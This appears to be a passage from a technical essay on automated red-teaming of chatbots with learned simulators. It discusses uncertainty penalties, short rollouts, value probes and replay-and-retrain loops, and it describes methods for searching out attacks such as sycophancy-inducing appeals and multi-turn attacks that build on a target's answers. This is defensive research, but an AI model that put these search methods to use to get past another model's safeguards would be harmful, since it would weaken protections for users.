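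*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that any uncertainty measure taken from a single simulator's own prediction stays low for exactly the things the model has never encountered. Its alternative is to train the model to attach an uncertainty estimate to each predicted state. The uncertainty builds up over a simulated run, and the agent gives less weight to what it learns from uncertain states. In tests, this estimate rose when a simulated run drifted from reality, while 17 earlier measures hardly moved or moved in the wrong direction.

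Among measures of uncertainty, disagreement between ensemble members has the best support from robotics research. Lu and colleagues tested it and other measures on runs in which agents had exploited the learned model. They trained agents without a penalty, chose the five whose predicted returns were most inflated, and replayed those agents' actions in the real environment. They then compared the true error at each step with the error each measure predicted.

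For a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between ensemble uncertainty and true error was 0.82 on ordinary recordings from other policies, but only 0.61 on the exploiting runs. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 on both. Two other, more complicated measures had almost no correlation with the running robot's errors. Ensemble uncertainty was also fairly good at ranking the worst 1% of errors above the rest, but a threshold that caught many of them would produce mostly false alarms.

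These agents trained without a penalty, so they were not rewarded for finding attacks whose uncertainty was underestimated. But a planner that optimises a penalised score will tend to find attacks for which the simulator overestimates success and the uncertainty measure underestimates the simulator's error. The penalty also doesn't catch errors that all the ensemble members share.

Another option is to penalize an attack by its distance from the nearest prompt in the simulator's training data, measured between a language model's internal representations of the two. This can catch unfamiliar prompts even when all the simulators agree on them. However, Lu and colleagues found that their learned models were sometimes accurate far from the training data, and that errors came in spikes instead of growing steadily with distance. A distance penalty would therefore remove some attacks that the simulator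 predicts correctly.

Finally, the team can train a separate model on past replays to predict the simulator's error, which is the difference between an attack's simulated and real scores. This method predicts the error directly, including errors that all the simulators share, but it needs many replays, and the predictions may be wrong for new kinds of attack.

Whichever estimate the team chooses, it can test the guarantee by replaying some of the planner's attacks on the target. If 20 out of 100 score lower there than their penalised scores, the penalty is too weak or the estimate misses some of the errors. The team could raise λ until only about five out of 100 score lower, and then check the new value on attacks from a fresh search.

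### The conflict between caution and discovery

The main objection to a penalty is that it steers the planner away from unfamiliar inputs, where many real weaknesses may lie. The simulator best predicts the results of attacks that appear in the target's past conversations, and developers have often already fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on these data makes predictions that are about ten times as uncertain for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent plays the first machine forever, however well the second one pays. An agent with no penalty tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one.

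Suppose ten tries are enough to tell which machine is better, and the agent plays 100 times. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent that tries it wins about 90 times, compared with about 50 for the cautious agent. If the second machine pays out only 10% of the time, the agent that tries it wins about 46 times, about four fewer than the cautious agent.

A red team is in a similar position, because a failed replay takes only a few queries. Suppose a search without a penalty finds 1,000 attacks that succeed on the simulator. Of these, 200 resemble the simulator's training data, and 100 of those also work on the target. The other 800 are unfamiliar, and 120 of them work on the target. The spurious rate, meaning the share that fail on the target, is 78%. A penalty that rejects every unfamiliar attack lowers this rate to 50%, but the team loses 120 of the 220 attacks that work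 on the target.

The penalty is worthwhile when the team can replay only a small share of the attacks, but not when it can replay them all. With 200 replays, the team would find 100 real weaknesses using the penalty, compared with about 44 if it chose at random from all 1,000 attacks. With 1,000 replays, it would find all 220 without the penalty and only 100 with it. A lower spurious rate can therefore come with fewer real weaknesses found, so a team that reports the rate should also report how many it found.

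The team could instead use the penalty to order its replays, starting with the 200 familiar attacks and then testing as many unfamiliar ones as it can. This works only if the planner produces unfamiliar attacks, which a strong penalty during the search may prevent. The team could therefore run one search with the penalty and another without it.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a comparable rule for AI agents. The agent uses a learned model's predictions only to discard unpromising plans, and it checks the facts in the real environment before committing to a plan. As a result, the model's errors mostly waste effort rather than produce plans that can't work. Wrongly discarding an option is more serious for a red team, because the option may be a real attack, which is what the team is trying to find.

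### Using uncertainty to choose what to test

Uncertainty can also count in an attack's favour. If the simulator is unsure about a promising attack, a replay may reveal a weakness that the team would otherwise miss. Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods for problems where each test takes a lot of time or resources, relies on this idea. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next test, and updates the model with the result.

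A common way to choose is by expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)]

where f(x) is the unknown score of candidate x and f⁺ is the best score so far. A candidate can do well because its predicted score is high or because its score is very uncertain. Uncertainty helps because a bad result counts as zero improvement, however bad it is.

Suppose the best replayed attack so far scored 0.75, and the standard deviation of each prediction in the flattery example is half its estimated error. The expected improvement is about 0.19 for the message in three languages, 0.18 for the poem presented as code, and 0.004 for the school prize. The team would replay the message in three languages first, with a disappointing result, and then the poem, which is the best attack. With the penalised scores, the team would have tested the poem last.

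Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, applied this to chatbots. They began with a large pool of messages, taken from existing dialogues or written by a language model. A Gaussian process predicted how offensive the target's reply to each message would be and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. The system sent a batch of messages to the real target, scored the replies with a classifier, and refitted the Gaussian process. To find many different failures, Lee and colleagues stopped raising f⁺ once a reply counted as offensive, and they subtracted a penalty for messages similar to earlier successes.

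With 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an older open chatbot, the share of messages that produced an offensive reply rose from 0.8% with random choice to 10.3% on one pool, and from 25.2% to 50.2% on another. With 5,000 queries to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, it rose from 10.7% to 40.4%. Every success came from the real target, so none depended on a simulator's errors, though the classifier may have misjudged some replies.

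The comparison with random choice doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed, because the predicted scores also guided the search. A much simpler rule sometimes did nearly as well. On the pool where random choice succeeded 25.2% of the time, choosing the messages that were themselves the most offensive succeeded 57.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Bayesian optimisation with the same information. Bayesian optimisation had a clearer advantage when Lee and colleagues removed offensive messages from the pools. The version that could edit messages then succeeded 15.6% and 21.2% of the time on two pools, compared with 5.4% and 7.8% for the best competing method.

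A red team could combine a Gaussian process with a substitute model. The planner would write whole conversations on the substitute, and the red team would use the Gaussian process to choose which to replay.

### Keeping prompts close to natural text

A simpler penalty makes no attempt to estimate the simulator's error. It lowers an attack's score when the text is unlike ordinary writing. If a message has n tokens w₁ to wₙ, a usual measure is

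−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier tokens)

where P comes from an ordinary language model. If each token has a probability of 1 in 20, the measure is 3.0. For garbled text with a probability of 1 in 5,000 per token, it is 8.5. Multiplied by a weight of 0.05, these give penalties of 0.15 and 0.43. For a planner trained by reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence from its original language model has a similar effect.

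Lee and colleagues used a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Their planner could change only a few words of a message from the pool, and a language model suggested the replacements. In the pool where 0.8% of randomly chosen messages caused failures, these edits raised the planner's failure rate from 10.3% to 39.1%. A planner may therefore not need to go far from natural text to find weaknesses. But this search received constant feedback from the real target, and small edits tested on a simulator might also find many of the simulator's errors.

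A fluent question about an obscure subject may be unlike anything in the simulator's training data, and a penalty on unnatural text would not reduce the simulator's error on it. The penalty would also reject strange strings of characters, even if they work on the target. That may be acceptable when the red team wants to know how the target will treat ordinary users, who seldom type such strings. Deliberate attackers have no reason to write naturally, so a team worried about them should also search without the penalty.

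## Short simulated rollouts

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of plans that depend on uncertain predictions. A red team can also make each plan depend on fewer predictions by simulating only the next message or two of a real conversation. This keeps errors from building up over many simulated turns, but it doesn't help when the attack is a single message.

### How errors compound

Suppose 10% of a simulator's replies differ from the target's in a way that matters to the attack. If the errors are independent, the chance that every reply is accurate is 90% for a one-message plan, 59% for a five-message plan, and 35% for a ten-message plan. The true figures for long plans are probably lower. After one wrong reply, the planner's next message responds to something the target never wrote, and the simulator has to continue a conversation that may be unlike any in its training data.

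In tasks that give a reward at every step, the expected error in total reward can grow with the square of the rollout's length. If a simulation has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about t%, and every step after the error can add false reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the expected false reward is at most about 0.5 over 10 steps and 2 over 20. If a red team scores only whether the whole attack succeeded, the score can be wrong by at most 1 per conversation, so the expected error grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to length, until it nears that limit.

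### MBPO

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced the standard way to keep simulated runs short, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). Many earlier methods started every simulated run at the beginning of the task, so the agent could practise the later parts only through long simulations. MBPO instead starts from situations that the agent really reached, including ones late in the task, and simulates a few steps from each. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

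1. Train an ensemble of models on all the real records so far.
2. Take an action in the real environment with the current policy and add the result to the records.
3. Draw many situations at random from the real records and simulate k steps from each with the current policy.
4. Update the policy on the simulated steps, 20 to 40 times for every real step.

The agent repeats the last three steps many times before it retrains the models. Bista notes that practical versions also train the policy on some real data, which limits the effect of the model's errors even when there are 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one.

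To choose k, Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far the policy's real return can fall below its return in branched rollouts. Their formula simplifies to

largest shortfall = (2r / (1 − γ)) × (γᵏp / (1 − γ) + km)

where r is the largest possible reward, p measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the records, and m is the model's error in the situations the current policy reaches. The term with p shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts depend less on where an outdated policy happened to go. The term with m grows, because longer rollouts depend more on the model.

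By this formula, a rollout of k steps is worth extending as long as γᵏp is greater than m. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the best length is seven steps if the model's error is 0.05 and three if it is 0.08. If the error is above 0.1, it is best not to use the model.

In their first, more pessimistic version of the limit, Janner and colleagues assumed that the model's error on a new policy could be as large as its error on the old one plus 2p. That sum is always greater than p, so the formula always gave zero as the best number of simulated steps. They then trained a model on one policy's data and measured its error as the policy changed. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data. A red team could run the same test by checking its simulator on messages from successive versions of its planner.

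On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also varied the rollout length for a hopping robot in a 1,000-step task. The best schedule started with one simulated step and grew to 15 during training, but using a single step throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the robot to learn effectively.

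Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation by comparing the hopping robot's returns in the model with its real returns, and found that the two were highly correlated. In the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. They suggest that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. But all these runs also used an ensemble, and they credit the combination, so the result doesn't show that short rollouts alone are enough.

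*Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) argues that MBPO's rollouts can't eliminate exploitation, and shortens them to one step. It also chooses more varied starting points, because random draws from the records produce many similar rollouts. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) keeps longer rollouts but adjusts their length according to where the model seems reliable. It notes that MBPO uses the real records both to train the model and to supply the starting points. Each rollout therefore begins in a situation the model has learned from, and longer rollouts can move further from it.

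### Planning again after every step

MBPO uses short rollouts to train a policy. A planner can also use them to choose each action. It simulates a few steps, takes only the first action, observes the real result and plans again, as PETS does. Engineers call this model predictive control.

In *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), a learned policy proposes five short series of actions at each step, and the planner improves each one slightly by following the model's gradient. The planner then takes the first action of the series with the highest predicted return. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They attribute this to the short planning horizon of 15 steps and to the constant replanning.

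I think the evidence for that explanation is thin. Spieler and Behnke measured the gap on only one task and did not compare it with the gap for a longer horizon or for a planner that never replanned. The method averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on this task, so there may have been little predicted reward to get wrong. The search also evaluated the model only 75 times per step, while two earlier planners evaluated it 120,000 times, so it had little opportunity to find the model's errors. The uncertainty penalty can't explain the small gap, because they left it out of this version.

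In their other results, planning further ahead sometimes lowered performance, which they think may be due to errors in the model. A planner that looked only one step ahead did worse than the policy it was meant to improve.

A short-horizon planner must also estimate the reward that will follow the last simulated step, and this estimate can be wrong even if the simulated steps are accurate. On a task with a running dog, episodes with larger errors in these estimates tended to have lower returns (the rank correlation was −0.59 for the Dream-MPC planner).

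### Drift in simulated text

Text simulators also get worse as a run continues. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compared two kinds of simulator on household chores, school science experiments and tasks in phone apps. One was an ordinary 27-billion-parameter language model, which writes from left to right. The other was an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, which starts from a blanked-out reply and fills in the words over several rounds, not always in order. Agents practised in both simulators, and automatic checks tested whether each simulated reply was consistent with the state of the environment.

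| Simulator | Replies passing in the first 5 turns | Replies passing after turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion model | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary language model | 96.1% | 89.4% |

Failures became more than two and a half times as common in both simulators. Even without this increase, many long runs would contain a failure. If 96.8% of replies passed at every turn and failures were independent, only 44% of 25-turn runs would have none. In practice, failures tend to cluster. Human reviewers noticed that once the diffusion model had simulated a tool error message, it often produced more. Runs that last more than 25 turns may also involve harder tasks, which could explain part of the increase.

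Some errors are easy to miss because each reply looks reasonable by itself. In one science experiment, the simulator let the agent pick up a thermometer at turn 6 and again at turns 15 and 17, although the agent was still holding it. When a language model graded 50 long runs in the phone apps for coherence, it gave the two simulators 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. A red team therefore can't rely on a judge to notice drift just by reading the simulated conversation.

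In the science experiments, Deshpande also replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The simulator's predicted outcome contradicted the real one in 5.6% of episodes for the diffusion model and 9.4% for the ordinary one. These figures include plans that failed only in simulation and count all episodes, not just simulated successes, so they aren't spurious rates. The agents' rewards also came from the replays, so the agents had nothing to gain by exploiting the simulator's errors. A planner rewarded for simulated success would probably produce more contradictions.

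These simulators also had more help than a simulator of a chatbot would. Their instructions listed the objects in the room and the rules of the environment. In the phone apps, ordinary software looked up the records, and the simulator only had to format them. No similar list of facts determines a chatbot's next reply.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact answer for the worst case. Its theorem allows a tolerance ε, so small value inversions don't count. Two policies form an inversion larger than ε if one is better by more than ε on the simulator and the other is better by more than ε on the target. In the clumsy poem example, the patient plan was ahead by 0.24 on the simulator and behind by 0.39 on the target, so a team with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept that inversion.

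The simulator's error, δ, is the total variation distance between its predictions and the target's replies, for whichever state and action make this distance largest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than ε exists as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With a tolerance of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, the square root is √(0.25 + 20) = 4.5, so H = (1.5 + 4.5)/2 = 3. With an error of 0.01, the square root is √(0.25 + 200), or about 14.15, and H is about 7.8. Making the simulator ten times as accurate lets the planner look only about 2.6 times as far ahead. The paper proves that the formula can't be improved, because for any longer horizon, some simulator and target with the same error have an inversion larger than ε.

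An effective horizon of 3 corresponds to a discount factor of 2/3, so rewards after the third message still count. A reward on the fifth message, for example, counts for about 20% of its full value. Jao and Lampinen's discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10. At that horizon, the simulator's error would have to be below about 0.006 to guarantee no inversion larger than 0.5.

No simulator of a language model is likely to meet that standard, because δ is the worst error over every possible conversation and message. If the simulator always complies with one strange prompt that the target always refuses, δ is 1, even if the simulator is accurate on everything else. The safe horizon is then only 1.5, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1/3.

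As with MOPO's guarantee, differences in wording alone can make δ large. Suppose a reply contains 100 places where either of two synonyms would fit. The target picks each half the time, while the simulator picks the first one 60% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.1 at each place but nearly 0.7 for the whole reply, even if the judge would score every version the same.

A red team could avoid the wording problem by sorting replies into a few classes, such as "refuses" and "complies". With these two classes, the distance is the difference between the simulator's and the target's refusal rates. If the simulator refuses a message 80% of the time and the target refuses it 75% of the time, the distance is 0.05. If no message had a larger distance, the safe horizon with a tolerance of 0.5 would be about 3.9.

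But the largest difference still covers every possible message, including the strange prompt that only the simulator obeys. The theorem also assumes that the state contains everything in the past that affects the next step, and a class such as "refuses" leaves some of it out. One refusal may end the subject, while another offers to help with a slightly different request and so gives the attacker an opening. This doesn't matter for a single message, since nothing follows the reply, but then the planning horizon is no longer the problem.

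Reply classes are more useful for measuring the simulator than for guaranteeing its safety. The team could start the simulator at different turns of real conversations it hasn't seen, feed it the attacker's recorded messages, and compare the classes of its replies with those of the target's replies one, two and three turns later. If the classes usually match for two turns and often differ by the third, the planner should look two turns ahead. This test measures the average error on recorded conversations, but the planner may still find messages on which the simulator does much worse.

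### Short rollouts in a conversation

In red teaming, the planner starts from a real conversation with the target. Suppose the target has just given kind but honest criticism of the clumsy poem. The planner writes ten possible next messages, simulates a reply to each, and then simulates three follow-up exchanges for each reply. It sends the target the message that led to the best simulated result, adds the target's real reply to the conversation, and plans again. A five-message attack takes 200 simulated replies and five real ones.

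Replaying a complete five-message plan would also take five real replies, but if the simulator was wrong about the first reply, the other four messages might make no sense. With replanning, a wrong prediction may waste one message, but the next message responds to what the target actually wrote. In the example with a 10% error rate, each decision depends on two simulated replies, which are both accurate 81% of the time, instead of five, which are all accurate 59% of the time. The real replies also make the simulator's next predictions more reliable, as real search results did in the simulated shop.

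If the message fails, the team can go back a turn and try the second-best message. It can also start from any turn of any recorded conversation, as MBPO does. Most recorded conversations may be alike, so the team should choose varied starting points.

An attack found this way has worked on the target at least once, but the planner adapted its messages to that conversation. The team still has to resend the same messages in new conversations to find out how often the attack works.

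A planner that looks only two turns ahead can miss slow attacks. Two turns are enough to find the grandmother's birthday, but an attack that needs six messages of preparation would look worthless after two. Jao and Lampinen mention a known kind of attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the target's own answers, so that no single message looks like an attack. A planner with a short horizon needs some way to recognize that such a conversation is going well.

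The more serious problem is that many attacks consist of one message. A simulator can be wrong about the first reply, and a rollout can't be shorter than one reply. A planner that compares 100,000 prompts, simulating one turn for each, still has 100,000 chances to find a false success. Replanning doesn't help either, because the attack is over once the target has replied.

Short rollouts probably protect against simulator errors better in robotics than they would in red teaming. A robot can move only slightly in one step, so after a few steps it is still close to a situation in the model's training data. But a message can contain anything, so a single one can take the simulator far from its training data. Even in a long conversation, a planner could put everything needed to exploit the simulator's errors into its next message.

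### Value Probes

In Jao and Lampinen's method, every reply in the search comes from the real target. Instead of simulating future replies, the planner uses a learned value function to estimate how much unwanted behaviour is likely to follow from the conversation so far.

To train it, they collect conversations in which a judge has scored every reply, then compute the value of each exchange, starting from the last. The value of the last exchange is its score. The value of each earlier exchange is its score plus 0.9 times the value of the next exchange. In the poem example, the target's first reply was honest, so most of the opening's value of 0.82 comes from the grandmother message, which scored 0.8.

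If a conversation branches, the next value can be either the average over the branches or the highest. Suppose the attacker also tried another second message, which scored 0.2. The average over the two branches is 0.5, so the opening is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 using the average and 0.82 using the highest. Jao and Lampinen call the first version the Expected Value Probe and the second the Max Value Probe.

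The probe is a very simple model. As the target processes an exchange, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Jao and Lampinen average the activations from one layer over all the tokens in the exchange, which gives a list h, and estimate the value as a weighted sum:

estimated value = w · h

Training adjusts only the weights w, with a separate probe for each behaviour. The target itself doesn't change.

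The search is a standard beam search that keeps four conversations open. At each of 12 turns, the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes two possible messages for each conversation, the target answers all eight, and the search keeps the four resulting conversations with the highest estimated values.

Jao and Lampinen tested it on 18 behaviours, including sycophancy and blackmail, in three sizes of the open model Gemma 3. They compared it with Petri, a widely used auditing tool in which the attacker itself decides when to continue a conversation and when to go back. Both methods had the same token budget. The table shows the highest judge score in each audit, averaged over all behaviours.

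| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, forecasts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Beam search guided by the probes raised peak scores by roughly 50% compared with Petri, with the largest gain on the smallest model. About two thirds of the improvement came from the beam search itself, which did much better than Petri even when it chose at random which conversations to keep. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. One lucky verdict from the judge can raise the peak score, which could favour some search methods over others. This should affect the comparison between the probes and random choice less, because both score the same number of replies.

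A well-behaved target provides few high scores to learn from, so Jao and Lampinen also trained probes on audits of the smallest model. They kept the old conversations and scores, ran the text through the larger model to get its activations, and fitted new weights. On the 12B and 27B models, these probes performed within about 0.01 of probes trained on the models' own conversations. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, both kinds of probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. A developer could therefore prepare probes for a new model before anyone has found a failure in it.

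The probes can be wrong, as some of Jao and Lampinen's earlier ones were. They trained those probes to detect a behaviour using contrasting replies written by a separate model. The probes scored 0.94 on test examples made the same way but averaged 0.51 on examples made in other ways, where 0.5 is guessing, apparently because they had learned the other model's writing style. An error like this would waste queries by sending the search down a poor branch, but it wouldn't produce a spurious attack, because the judge scores the target's real replies. The search also has little opportunity to exploit the probe's errors, because the probe only ranks eight conversations at a time. A planner that rewrote its messages thousands of times to raise the probe's estimate would be much more likely to exploit them.

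Value Probes therefore avoid the simulator's errors but need more real queries, 96 per audit. They also require the target's activations, which developers have for their own models but outsiders lack for commercial ones. An outside red team could instead use forecasts by Claude Opus 4.8, which needs only the text of the conversation to predict how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the coming turns. In the experiments, these forecasts were about as useful as the probes, but each audit needed 288 extra calls to a large model.

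## Testing candidates on the real target and retraining the simulator

Ensembles, penalties and short rollouts are meant to keep the planner away from the simulator's errors. A red team that can still query the target can also correct those errors as the planner finds them, because each failed replay shows the reply the simulator should have predicted.

### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

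1. Train the simulator on the target's recorded replies.
2. Search for attacks on the simulator.
3. Replay the most promising candidates on the target.
4. Add the target's replies to the training data.
5. Retrain the simulator and search again.

Suppose the simulator produces lavish praise for the clumsy poem after a mention of the grandmother's birthday, but the target repeats its criticism. The team adds the real reply to the training data. The retrained simulator should then predict criticism at that point, and perhaps after similar sentimental appeals, so the planner has to search for a different attack. Before adding a failed replay, the team should rule out other causes, such as a mistake by the judge, because training on a wrong label would introduce a new error into the simulator.

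MBPO and the attack on image classifiers by Ma and colleagues already use parts of this loop, since both keep updating their models with new real data.

### Origins in robot learning and program verification

In robot learning, the best-known version is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. A robot that learns to drive by copying an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no example of how to steer back. With DAgger, the robot drives, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reaches, and the robot retrains on the old and new examples together. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) points out that DAgger requires an expert and access to the environment. A red team gets both from the target, because the target's reply to any message is the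 correct answer for the simulator to learn.

Program verification has a similar method. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents a way to prove that hardware designs meet their specifications, even when a design has too many states to check individually. The method merges similar states to make a smaller, abstract model. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a traffic light always turns red again. If the abstract model merges green and yellow into a single "go" state, the model's light can stay on "go" forever. The real light can't stay on green or yellow forever, so this counterexample is spurious. The method then splits the merged state and checks the new model.

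The method decides which state to split by following the counterexample through the real design until the two no longer match. A red team can similarly follow a failed attack of several messages to the first simulated reply that differs in an important way from the target's. That reply is the error to correct, because the later simulated replies continue a conversation the target never had.

Clarke and colleagues' abstract model can do everything the real design can do, and more, so if it has no counterexample, neither does the design. For a large class of specifications, the method is guaranteed to end with either a real counterexample or a proof that there is none. A learned simulator offers no such guarantee, because the target may misbehave in ways that the simulator never does. The number of possible messages is also unlimited, so the planner may keep finding new errors in the simulator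 however many the team corrects.

### How many real tests the loop saves

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) applies the loop to slow engineering models, one of which takes about 84 minutes to simulate a satellite's day in orbit. Its system, ARIsTEO, fits a fast approximation to a single run of the original model, then searches the approximation for an input that violates the requirements. ARIsTEO then runs the original model on that input. If the violation doesn't occur, it adds the run to its data and refits the approximation.

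On five smaller models, ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of its attempts, compared with 24% for a search on the original models given equivalent time. The whole gain came from three of the models, where ARIsTEO succeeded 75% of the time and the search on the original models 35%. On the other two, both methods succeeded about 7% of the time, perhaps because those models were harder to approximate.

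ARIsTEO also found violations of all three requirements tested on the satellite, in about four hours each. The direct search found none for the two strictest requirements, but it had time for only about two runs in four hours. ARIsTEO succeeded in its first round every time, before any retraining, so the satellite results show the value of searching an approximation but don't test whether retraining it helps.

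*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes a more recent system that needed even fewer real tests. The system learns equations for the motion of a magnet that a controller holds in the air, then uses them to calculate inputs that should make the controller fail. For one requirement, it needed three real experiments on average, while tools that don't model the magnet's motion needed between 27 and 386. For the hardest requirement, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, each limited to ten experiments.

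These savings may not carry over to chatbots, because the motion of a magnet with a single input is much easier to learn than a language model's replies. Retraining may also have contributed little here. When the system needed more than one round, it was usually because the calculation had failed to find a solution, not because the learned equations were wrong.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, which leaves the learned model unchanged and excludes each spurious counterexample from the next search. This would help little with text, because a planner could avoid the exclusion by changing one word. Excluding all similar messages would work better, but it might also exclude real attacks.

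### Using a simulated failure as a starting point

An attack that fails on replay may still be close to one that works. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) used failures from a crude driving simulator to guide a search in a more detailed one. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent by reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. In the paper's main example, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and the agent controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors.

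The agent first finds a collision in the crude simulator. The backward algorithm then places the agent in the detailed simulator, ten steps before the end of that run, and trains it to cause a collision from there. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves four steps earlier, until the agent can cause a collision from the beginning. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, the method rejects the original collision as spurious. This usually takes little computation, because the first attempts are short.

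| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps with the backward algorithm | Detailed steps in a direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (longer steps) | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Precision (rounded numbers) | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| Tracking of the pedestrian | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| The car's perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm needed 5% to 44% as many detailed steps as the direct search. But in three of the four cases, it took more steps in total, counting the crude ones. In the third case, it used 112,000 crude steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, so it saved computation only if a crude step needed less than about 23% of the computation of a detailed one.

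A red team could adapt the method to a five-message attack that failed on replay. It would send the first four messages to the target and search for a fifth that works after the target's real replies. If it found one, it would keep only the first three messages and search for the last two, and so on back to the start. Unlike pasting simulated replies into the conversation, this ends with an attack that works on the target from the first message.

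### Predicting when two simulators agree

A team can also learn when to trust the simulator instead of correcting it. SimFusion, which Sorokin and colleagues built to test self-driving software, chooses between a crude and a detailed simulator for each test. Before the search, they ran 592 driving scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on whether the software passed. During the search, SimFusion used the crude simulator only if the predicted chance of agreement was above 80%.

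Across three driving scenarios, SimFusion found an average of 156 confirmed failures per run, 2.1 times the 74 found with the detailed simulator alone. It also used 31% fewer detailed simulations, 3,085 instead of 4,500. The 3,085 figure appears to leave out the 592 simulations used to train the classifier. Including them makes the reduction 18%.

The classifier accounts for only part of the improvement. When Sorokin and colleagues chose between the simulators at random instead, SimFusion outperformed this version by 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. In the motorway scenario, SimFusion found 2.7 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, so the random version must have found about 2.2 times as many. Most of the gain there seems to have come from mixing the two simulators.

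The crude simulators were useful even though nearly all the failures they produced were spurious. In the 592 scenarios, only 6.5% of the crude simulator's failures for one driving system, and 9.3% for the other, also occurred in the detailed simulator.

A red team could train a similar classifier on its past replays to predict whether the simulator and the target will agree on a candidate. It would accept the simulator's result where the classifier predicted agreement and test the remaining candidates on the target. An uncertainty penalty would instead steer the planner away from those remaining candidates.

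The classifier may need retraining too. Sorokin and colleagues checked a small sample of its predictions during the search. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, had fallen from 0.87 to 0.74 in the emergency-braking scenario but had barely changed in the motorway scenario.

### Repairing a simulator from people's judgements

If a team has no queries left, it may be able to correct the simulator using people's judgements. Bhamidipaty and colleagues developed RENEW for this purpose. A person compares two simulated outcomes and picks the more realistic one. If the simulator gives outcomes A and B the probabilities P(A) and P(B), it predicts that the person will pick A with probability

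P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Training adjusts the simulator to make the person's choices more likely. Suppose the simulator gives the gushing reply a probability of 0.6 and the honest criticism 0.15. This implies an 80% chance that someone who knows the target will find the gushing reply more realistic. If that person picks the criticism, training shifts probability towards it. The person has to be asked which reply is more realistic, because someone asked which reply made the attack more successful would pick the gushing one and reinforce the error.

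RENEW mostly collects comparisons from situations where an ensemble's members disagree. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. But software that knew the right answers made all the comparisons, and the experiments measured the simulator's errors, not whether a planner could still exploit them.

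Comparisons also carry much less information than real outcomes. Simulators trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become as accurate as those trained on 1,000 real steps. People can easily see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but few could say how a particular chatbot would answer an unusual prompt. If the team can query the target, a replay is therefore likely to be far more useful than a comparison.

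### When a simulator pays for itself

In the earlier example, 7.4% of the attacks that succeeded on the simulator were real. The team therefore needs about 14 target queries for each confirmed attack, compared with 1,000 if it tries candidates at random. This assumes that each replay takes one query. With p, s and f again standing for the share of candidates that are real attacks, the share of those that the simulator flags, and the false alarm rate,

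target queries per confirmed attack = 1 + (1 − p)f / (ps)

If the search drifts towards inputs where the false alarm rate is 10% instead of 1%, the number rises to about 126. That is still far below 1,000, but most of the benefit is lost.

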